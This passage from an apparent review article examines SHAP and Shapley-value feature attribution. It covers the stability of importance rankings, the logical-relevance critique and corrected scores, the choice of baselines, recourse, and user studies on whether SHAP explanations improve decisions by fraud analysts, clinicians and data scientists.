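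To remedy this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle every column independently and explain the shuffled rows. In the example, this raises the mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ to 0.67. They prove that if a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's score on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error below $M^2\varepsilon$ on that data. A similar guarantee covers KernelSHAP. But the bound is loose. With $M = 30$ features and a score of 0.001, it is 0.9, whereas predicting ½ for every row never gives an error above 0.25.

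Correlated features cause a different problem. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) compares Shapley importance with LOCO (leave out covariates), the rise in error after dropping one feature and refitting. If 20 columns are identical, the Shapley value gives each a twentieth of the credit, so a cut-off could remove them all. LOCO gives each column zero, which is correct in that any one of them can be dropped, but could lead an analyst to drop all 20. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values do not solve the correlation problem and take far more computation. They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use small counterexamples to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of selection.

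In practical tests, Shapley methods have had little advantage over permutation importance. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random feature subsets and correlated their performance with each subset's total importance. SAGE's correlations ranged from 0.49 on images of digits to 0.99 on bank marketing, and permutation importance was within about 0.003 of SAGE on all five datasets. SAGE was better at identifying the most useful pixels for a digit classifier. *Strategic inputs* (2025) compares a Shapley-based method called ShapG with permutation importance on ten datasets, keeping the top 80% of features. Both methods reduced classification accuracy by less than 4% on average, and permutation importance was more reliable for regression. *MinShap* (2026) treats feature selection as a multiple-testing problem, and in simulations its method was more efficient than repeating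 a selection procedure on many subsamples.

### How much the rankings change

Retraining can change which features rank highest. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air, and repeated this 20 times with new data splits. They compared the resulting lists of top five features using Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists that share three of their five features score 0.43, and lists that share four score 0.67. The averages were 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks.

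A high correlation between full feature rankings can hide differences among the most important features. In the freight study, the full rankings from different models had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, largely because every model gave most of the 47 features almost no importance. The average similarity between the models' top five features was only 0.44, although the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. The high correlations in two other papers could hide similar differences. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between cross-validation folds. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average correlations between random seeds of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network.

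In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain why correlated features are especially likely to swap places in importance rankings. If two features are interchangeable in the data, equally good models can rely mainly on either one. A ranking that describes each model faithfully must then change between models, unless it reports a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they think the true share is probably higher because their survey had limited power to detect instability. They propose averaging mean absolute SHAP over at least 25 models. This average is steadier, but it describes a group of models, so it cannot replace an explanation of the single model a bank or hospital has deployed.

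The background data add further variation. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care, using 100 background samples of each size. They split each feature ranking into quarters and measured how much each quarter overlapped across samples. With 100 background rows, the Jaccard similarity was 0.90 for the top quarter and 0.79 for the second. With 1,000 rows, it rose to 0.94 and 0.86. The number of explained rows may matter less, as *φ-Table* (2025) reports stable rankings from small samples in its tests. Individual explanations can vary more. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the leading feature for a prediction ranked first in only 70% of repeated KernelSHAP runs on one dataset, compared with about 96% on two others.

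### Confidence intervals and tests

The simplest standard error for mean absolute SHAP is the standard deviation of a feature's absolute SHAP values divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of explained rows. In the two-feature example, this is 0.06 for 100 rows, so a 95% interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.92. This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of rows. Error in estimating the SHAP values also pushes the score upwards, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. If a feature's true SHAP values are all zero and the estimates have normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, its score will be about 0.04 however many rows the analyst explains.

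SAGE's credits keep their signs, so random errors in them can cancel. The algorithm estimates the standard error of each feature's credit as it runs and can use the same stopping rule as KernelSHAP. Confidence intervals based on these standard errors cover sampling error for one trained model and one dataset, and do not show how the credits would change after retraining.

For retraining, Caraker and colleagues test each pair of features across several models. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in importance, $s$ is its standard deviation and $K$ is the number of models, the test statistic is

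$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{s/\sqrt{K}}$$

They call the pair's order unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. If a pair passes, its average order is fairly certain, but individual models may still rank the features differently. With 25 models, an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, $Z$ is 2.0 and the pair passes. If the differences are normally distributed, about 34% of individual models would rank the two features in the opposite order.

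Williamson and Feng's SPVIM provides statistical inference for Shapley importance in the population the data came from. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that the number of feature subsets SPVIM samples must grow in proportion to the number of rows, which can mean refitting the model thousands of times.

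## Do Shapley values answer the right question?

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 80 for the patient with a fever and a cough might ask several questions:

- What would change the prediction? If either symptom went away, the risk would fall to 0.
- What does the model rely on? The tree uses both columns, and it predicts 80 only when both say yes.
- What made the patient ill? The tree can't show this, because the answer depends on causes in the world.
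- Does the fever matter at all in this case? It does, because the prediction would be different without it.

Fever's SHAP value of 30 is its average contribution to the gap between this patient's risk and the average risk, taken over both orders in which we could learn about the symptoms. It does not directly answer any of these questions.

Since 2023, the computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have argued that even exact SHAP values can badly mislead people who want to know which features matter.

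### A decisive feature with a value of zero

The critics' smallest example, in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has two yes-or-no features. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75.

For the case (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees this output whatever $x_2$ is, so one might expect $x_1$ to get all the credit. The SHAP calculation gives it none:

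| Order | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If $x_2$ comes first, the expected output is already 1.25, because half of the rows with $x_2 = 1$ return 3/2. Learning $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, so the two contributions of $x_1$, 0.25 and −0.25, cancel.

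The effect can be made arbitrarily large. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), the outputs for $x_1 = 0$ are $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, and the SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1) are 0 and $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore gives $x_2$ more credit, while $x_1$ still gets zero.

The critics define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here the only such set contains $x_1$ alone, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. One can also define a feature as relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values one could change to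 alter the prediction.

### How general the problem is

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the `shap` library's output with exact Shapley values and found that the feature rankings almost never matched. They also found that the exact values conflicted with the paper's definition of feature relevance, so better estimates would not remove the conflict.

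Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk, reports how often such conflicts occur among all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. Explaining each function at each of its 16 inputs gives 1,048,576 cases:

| Conflict | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP value | 74.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger SHAP value than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 10.0% |
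| A relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value and a relevant one has zero | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all, ignoring signs | 0.2% |

These percentages weight every possible function equally, whereas training does not pick functions at random. They show that the conflicts are not rare exceptions, but they do not estimate the error rate for real models.

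Some of the early examples could also be criticized for treating class labels as numbers. One decision tree had the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, and averaging class labels may be meaningless. Létoffé and colleagues responded with models that predict real numbers. One is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. It has the same SHAP values, 0 and $\alpha$, and fixing $x_1$ at 1 still guarantees an output of 1. They also outline how to make the model differentiable any chosen number of times.

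The decision tree is still useful because it shows where the conflict comes from. It returns 1 whenever its first feature is 1. For one such input, the SHAP values of the three features are 0, 0.083 and −0.5. Changing the outputs of two leaves from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 changes the SHAP values to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222. No input whose first feature is 1 can reach either leaf, but both affect the averages SHAP uses.

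### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics do not reject the Shapley value. Marques-Silva blames only the value function, and the group's corrected SHAP scores apply the usual Shapley formula to a different game:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In each ordering, a feature gets credit only if adding it makes the known features sufficient. In the smallest example, this always happens when $x_1$ is added, so the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The game resembles those that Shapley and Martin Shubik used in 1954 to measure voting power, where a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. The game also works for classes with no numerical order, such as types of tumour.

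The group had earlier tried a milder change, which used the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in $S$ are fixed. This gives 1/2 and 0 in the smallest example. It removed the conflicts the group had found for models with more than two classes, but not those for yes-or-no classifiers.

For numerical predictions, the user has to choose a tolerance $\delta$, the largest change in output that they would ignore. In the smallest example, any tolerance below 0.5 gives scores of (1, 0). With a tolerance between 0.5 and 1.5, outputs of 1 and 3/2 count as the same, so either feature alone is sufficient and the scores become (1/2, 1/2). With a tolerance of 1.5 or more, no feature is needed and both score zero.

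### nuSHAP and the comparison with SHAP

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores by sampling feature orders with Castro and colleagues' algorithm. Proving that a set of features is sufficient can be very slow for a complex model, so nuSHAP searches a sample of rows for a counterexample, meaning a row that matches the case on every feature in the set but has a different prediction. If it finds none, it treats the set as sufficient.

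The result is therefore only as good as the sample. Continuous features cause the same matching problem as for conditional values. If no other patient in the sample has the same temperature, that temperature will seem to guarantee the prediction by itself.

To compare nuSHAP with the `shap` library, the researchers recorded the rows that the library sampled and gave the same rows to nuSHAP. They explained 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images of handwritten digits. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of each ranking, and looked only at the top five features. The table uses rankings by absolute SHAP value. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random rankings, which is about $1.78/M$ for five or more features:

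| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 0.00 | 0.002 |

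Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated. That is true of the digits, but on all ten tabular datasets the overlap is above chance, and on iris it is high. They also find it surprising that the overlap is never exactly 1, but the usual form of the measure can't exceed about 0.97 when it stops at five features, and 0.97 is the highest value they report.

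Low overlap shows that the choice of game matters in practice, but it can't establish which game is better because the experiment has no independent measure of importance.

### What "misleading" assumes

Létoffé and colleagues state that a score is "misleading" if it conflicts with their definition of relevance. The corrected scores agree with that definition by construction, so they cannot be misleading in this sense. Someone who wants to know why a prediction differs from the average has no reason to accept the definition.

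In the fever-and-cough tree, having no cough guarantees a risk of 0. Fever is therefore irrelevant for a patient with a fever and no cough, and its SHAP value of +10 counts as a mistake. But the +10 reflects a real property of the tree, because a fever doubles the expected risk from 20 to 40 when the cough is unknown. The same applies to many of the conflicts in the first row of the four-feature table. Marques-Silva gives the example of a model that returns 1 if at least one of four features is 1, applied to a case where only the fourth is 1. The other three features are irrelevant, but their SHAP values are about −0.06 each because each 0 rules out one way of getting a 1.

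Corrected scores also discard information that many users want:

| Patient | Risk | SHAP values (fever, cough) | Corrected scores (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 80 | 30, 30 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Fever only | 0 | 10, −30 | 0, 1 |
| Neither symptom | 0 | −10, −10 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The patient with both symptoms and the patient with neither get the same corrected scores, although their risks are 80 and 0. The scores have no sign, and they add up to 1 whenever the prediction depends on any feature. They can also hide large differences between the features' effects. Suppose a model adds 50 points for one symptom and 1 point for another. For a patient with both, SHAP gives 25 and 0.5 if each symptom is equally likely to be present or absent. The corrected scores are 1/2 each at any tolerance below 1 point, because guaranteeing the prediction to within that tolerance requires knowing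 whether each symptom is present.

Both games measure what happens to the prediction when some features are fixed and the others vary. SHAP averages over the values of the other features, while the corrected game uses the worst case, so a single exception makes a set of fixed features insufficient. An engineer needs a worst-case guarantee to certify that a braking system will respond to an obstacle. For a risk score, an average is usually more informative because some exception nearly always exists.

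The critics have a stronger case about how people interpret a Shapley value of zero. The null-player axiom gives a value of zero to any feature with no influence, but the converse does not hold, so a feature with a value of zero can still influence the output. In the smallest example, an analyst who discarded $x_1$ because its value was zero, or tried to change the output by changing $x_2$, would make a serious mistake.

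He and Shaposhnik (2025), whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its extensive use, its contribution to discoveries reported in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. They are right about popularity, but constructed examples do not show that any particular published conclusion is wrong. The case for reassessment is strongest where researchers took a SHAP value as proof that a feature did or did not matter.

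### Choosing what to compare with

Kumar and colleagues criticize SHAP from the perspective of the people who receive its explanations. They cite research in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people explain an event by contrasting it with something else they expected. SHAP contrasts a prediction with the average prediction, which may not match any real case. In the fever-and-cough tree, the average risk is 20, but every patient has a risk of either 0 or 80.

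They also doubt that averaging over every possible contrast is a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts more useful than others. In one of their examples, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because the wings would not have grown without it but would have grown with only one of the mutations. The Shapley value partly reflects this preference. Against a baseline beetle with neither mutation and at a different temperature, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The corrected game gives the same figures.

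Merrick and Taly (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Explanation Game*, propose that users choose the comparison deliberately. The user first asks a contrastive question, which determines the reference cases. For example, to explain why a grading program gave an essay a B+ rather than an A−, the next grade up, the user should compare it with essays that received an A− instead of with all essays.

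They tested this on a model that predicts loan defaults. It gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval. The table shows the attributions for four of the model's five features, first with all applications as references and then with only the accepted ones:

| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
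| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts matter most in both columns. The other three features appear to have played a part in the rejection only when one compares the applicant with people who were accepted.

Merrick and Taly also warn against reporting only the average over references, because positive and negative attributions can cancel. For one prediction in a bike-rental model, the hour of the day had an average attribution of 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute attribution against more than 60% of the individual references. Merrick and Taly suggest checking the spread or grouping references that lead to similar attributions. For one person in a model that predicts high income, education had an average attribution of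 −0.01, but against one group of references, about 2% of the data, it was −0.47.

The same check explains the zero in the critics' smallest example. These are the attributions for (1, 1) against each possible reference:

| Reference | Its output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

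The average of zero for $x_1$ comes from two opposite effects that cancel. Someone who asks why the output is 1 instead of 1.5 correctly learns that $x_1$ accounts for the whole difference. But choosing a reference does not fully answer the critics. With (0, 0) as the reference, $x_2$ gets twice as much credit as $x_1$, although changing $x_1$ alone would have raised the output from −0.5 to 1. This is because the Shapley value also counts the order in which $x_2$ changes first, raising the output to 1.5.

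An organization that can choose the references also has some control over the answer. A lender that compares a rejected applicant only with people with the same income will always find that income contributed nothing. An organization that gives an explanation to an applicant or a regulator should therefore say which cases it used as references.

### Products, sums and interactions

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the Shapley value is poorly suited to non-additive models. They consider a model that multiplies together independent features, each with mean zero. If $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger than the other. With $d$ features, each gets $1/d$ of the prediction, regardless of the feature's value.

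They present this as a problem with the additivity axiom, but dropping that axiom would not change the result. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so the features are interchangeable in the game, and symmetry and efficiency alone require an equal split. The equal split comes from the value function, which measures each feature against an average of zero. With the single baseline (1, 1) instead, the SHAP values are 4.95 for $x_1$, which is above its baseline, and −4.95 for $x_2$, which is below.

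Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg (2022) describe more precisely which models suit SHAP in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. For a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function $f_i$ of each feature, the marginal SHAP value of feature $i$ is $f_i(x_i) - E[f_i(X_i)]$. Plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's values therefore reproduces $f_i$, apart from a constant shift, so SHAP completely and accurately describes what such a model does with the feature.

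This correspondence fails when features interact. Bordt and von Luxburg propose $n$-Shapley values, which report interactions among up to $n$ features as separate terms. They prove that these terms recover a generalized additive model with interactions of up to order $n$. In the critics' smallest example, the separate effects are 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, and the interaction is −0.5. SHAP gives half of the interaction to each feature, which reduces the attribution for $x_1$ to zero. Listing the interaction separately shows that $x_1$ matters. However, the list can get long, since a model with 30 features has 435 pairs.

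### Changing the prediction

People affected by a decision often want to know how to get a better one, which researchers call recourse. Kumar and colleagues use a one-feature model to show that a SHAP value can mislead people seeking recourse. The model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. Someone with $x = 1$ gets a score of 2, and the average score is 0, so the SHAP value of $x$ is 2. A score of 2 is the highest possible, and raising $x$ to 2 would lower it to 1. But because $x$ is above average and its SHAP value is positive, the person might think that a higher $x$ would raise the score further.

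Using a successful applicant as the baseline doesn't solve this. A feature's Shapley value averages many contributions, and only one of them is the effect of changing that feature alone to the successful applicant's value. The others measure the effect when the person has also changed some of the remaining features.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any attribution method that satisfies efficiency and additivity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, when the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks. In the worst case, using the attributions to infer how the model behaves near an input is no better than random guessing. The result extends to finding recourse and to identifying features the model should not rely on. This is because very different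 models can have the same attributions. For example, the model $g(x) = 2x$ also returns 2 at $x = 1$ and averages 0, so its SHAP value there is 2, the same as for Kumar and colleagues' model $f$. Yet raising $x$ increases the output of $g$ and lowers the output of $f$. Attributions can still be informative for some models, and they can be reliable for one known to be linear. To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating it repeatedly on changed inputs.

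Developers also have direct tests for many of the questions they ask when deciding whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues list several of these questions, such as whether a data-processing step contains an error, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, and whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. A developer can use a feature's implausible SHAP value to decide where to start looking. But to find out whether the model would be more accurate without that feature, the developer has to retrain the model without it and measure the change in accuracy.

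## Whether SHAP helps the people who use it

Even if a SHAP value does not exactly answer a user's question, it may still be useful. Researchers have tested whether SHAP helps people understand the model, make the right decision more often, decide faster, and feel more confident. To isolate what SHAP adds, a study has to compare people who see the model's score and SHAP values with people who see the score alone. If the comparison group sees only the raw data, any benefit could come from the score instead.

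### Understanding the model

Lundberg and colleagues had 34 crowd workers divide 60 points of risk between fever and cough. The workers most often divided the points equally, as SHAP does, and Lundberg and colleagues took this as a sign that SHAP's division is the most natural one. The result is weak support for SHAP, because other rules, including the Banzhaf value, give the same answer. The workers could also see the whole decision tree, so they were explaining a model they already understood. The study is therefore little evidence of whether SHAP values help people with a model too large to read.

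A more demanding test is to have people predict a model's output. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) cites a 2014 experiment in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko's explanations significantly improved such predictions. But *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points to research in which success at this test did not predict how well explanations helped people with a real task.

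Data scientists often misread SHAP's output. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore an income model. Five used the `shap` library, and six used a tool that displays generalized additive models. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. Participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

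For one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average. This made predicted income jump at that age, but only four participants found the jump suspicious. One SHAP user ran a statistical test and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" SHAP had described the model correctly, but the model and the test both used the same faulty data.

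Kaur and colleagues then ran a preregistered survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, again assigning each at random to one of the two tools. The SHAP group read the plots less accurately, felt less sure of understanding them and found the task more mentally demanding. Across both groups, only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in a plot of a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all.

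Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were less confident in the model but just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model just as ready for use. People with more machine-learning experience were more cautious about deploying it. The survey documents misuse, but because everyone in it had a tool, it doesn't show whether people were better or worse off with SHAP than with no explanation.

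People outside data science have trouble with the plots too. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated the clarity of SHAP plots at 1.55 on average when shown the plots alone, and at 3.28 when a language model added an explanation written for the context. Doctors' ratings rose from 3.25 to 4.2. However, people can rate an explanation as clear and still misread it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data-protection law, one participant called the SHAP plot "too difficult for me" and two others thought it might mislead.

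### Decision accuracy

Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP helps people tell a model's correct alerts from its false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to classify people as earning more than $50,000. They saw each case with the model's confidence score, then again with SHAP values added. The students' accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not significant, and a further test ruled out an effect of five percentage points or more.

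Seeing each case twice may have encouraged the students to keep their first answers, so each participant in a second experiment saw each case only once. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school mathematics grades. SHAP again had no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or harm.

The explanations changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. Noticing more features did not measurably improve their answers.

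Professionals who know the data might make better use of the same information. Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) with three fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed purchases that the retailer's model could not clearly accept or reject. They worked first with only the transaction data, then also with the model's score, and finally with the six largest attributions as well.

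Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new transactions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, which the earlier study had raised to 50%, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions, because blocking a good customer and approving a fraud have different costs. They added one condition that replaced the explanation with randomly chosen features and another that replaced it with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp.

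| What the analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues: accuracy | Time | Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy | Revenue lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and random features | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
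| Data, score and irrelevant features | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In the first study, the analysts were less accurate with the score than with the data alone. Adding SHAP seems to have recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the analysts did no better with SHAP than with the data alone. In the second study, the score improved accuracy, but SHAP added no further improvement, and random features did just as well as SHAP.

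The difference in the share of fraud is a more likely explanation for the conflict than expertise, since the same analysts took part in both studies. They approved most transactions in both, which is sensible when 15% are fraudulent but misses most of the fraud when half are. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix did not match what the analysts expected and so made their decisions worse. In their own study, approving every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, so revenue lost is a better measure than accuracy. Revenue lost did not differ significantly between SHAP and the score alone.

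Both studies introduced new information in a fixed order, so neither could separate the effect of that information from the effect of practice. The findings also come from three analysts at one company and may not hold for other reviewers.

A broader study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from April 2026, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, on five datasets ranging from maternal health to card payments. Participants saw cases in random order, with either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP that differed only in how they filled in absent features. All eight versions used the same screen layout, with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons.

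No version significantly changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 times the odds with no explanation, for the marginal version, to 1.19 times, for a version that draws each absent feature independently. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect for any particular version. The 95% interval for the marginal version, for example, runs from about 0.5 to 1.1.

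Medical studies have reported larger gains, but often without testing the model's predictions alone. In a 2026 lung-cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten real cases, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy at predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. They identified 87% of the positive cases, up from 72%, but also had slightly more false positives. The predictions alone might have produced the same improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this objection to an earlier experiment by Lundberg's group, in which a model with SHAP helped five anaesthesiologists anticipate low blood oxygen during surgery.

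*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested whether explanations help beyond the AI's predictions alone, though its explanations were not SHAP values. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was small, but it shows that the null results for SHAP in fraud review do not carry over to every kind of explanation. The task was also different, since a dermatologist can check an explanation against the skin image itself.

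### Speed

People can review cases faster with a model's score and SHAP than with the data alone, but the speedup seems to come from the score. In Jesus and colleagues' study, the average review took 59.5 seconds with the data alone, 44.6 with the score added, and 45.7 with both the score and SHAP. In the later fraud study, SHAP significantly slowed the analysts, from 51.3 to 67.3 seconds.

About 6 of the extra 16 seconds come from how Amarasinghe and colleagues counted time. They added ten minutes for every transaction an analyst passed to a senior colleague, which happened in 3.2% of cases with SHAP and 2.2% with the score alone. SHAP was also the first type of explanation the analysts saw. They reviewed cases faster with the random features, which came later, perhaps because they had learned to ignore explanations.

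In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' data, the effect on review speed depended on the version of SHAP. Compared with no explanation, the median review took 16% longer when the baseline was all zeros and 11% longer when absent values were drawn uniformly from their possible range. The other six versions changed the median time by no more than 6%.

SHAP did not make the task feel easier either. In Weerts and colleagues' first experiment, students rated their mental effort at 4.81 out of 9 with SHAP and 4.74 without. The cases in that experiment had only five features, so there was little for an explanation to simplify.

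### Confidence and trust

Fraud analysts were fully sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the model's score and 27% with SHAP. The increase from 24% to 27% was not significant, although the increases for two other explanation methods were. The analysts rated the information they were given as high quality in 64% of cases with SHAP, up from 54% with the score alone. These ratings fell sharply when the explanations showed random or irrelevant features. The analysts could evidently tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, but Amarasinghe and colleagues found no corresponding change in the quality of the analysts' decisions.

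Confidence rose more in the 2026 comparison. The odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional SHAP values as with no explanation, and 1.55 times as high with a version that uses cases altered to reach a different prediction. The smallest of the eight odds ratios was 1.02. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the effect as consistent, but given their standard errors, four of the eight increases are compatible with no effect, including the 1.11 for the marginal version.

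They warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system more than it deserves. Extra confidence without extra accuracy is worrying, but automation bias also means accepting the system's mistakes, and they did not report whether people followed wrong predictions more often. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* raises the same concern about clinicians who agreed with an AI's advice on hospital admission 86% of the time. That figure does not compare their behaviour with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations made them too compliant.

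Participants were most likely to call an explanation clear when it came from the version that draws each absent feature independently, but a different version made them most confident. Drawing features independently creates more unrealistic combinations than the marginal version does. Common technical tests of explanation quality did not predict either rating. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use.

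Clinicians often rate SHAP favourably. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation, though no single kind met all their needs. Five clinicians also rated SHAP favourably in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, which cautions that such ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. The fraud studies support that caution, since the analysts' ratings were unrelated to their results.

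Regular use of SHAP explanations does not show that people understand them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system that gave nurses SHAP explanations of their shift assignments after an hour of training. Of 156 nurses, 82 looked at the explanations regularly, and those who used them more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations. Nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

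## SHAP in tabular machine learning and regulated industries

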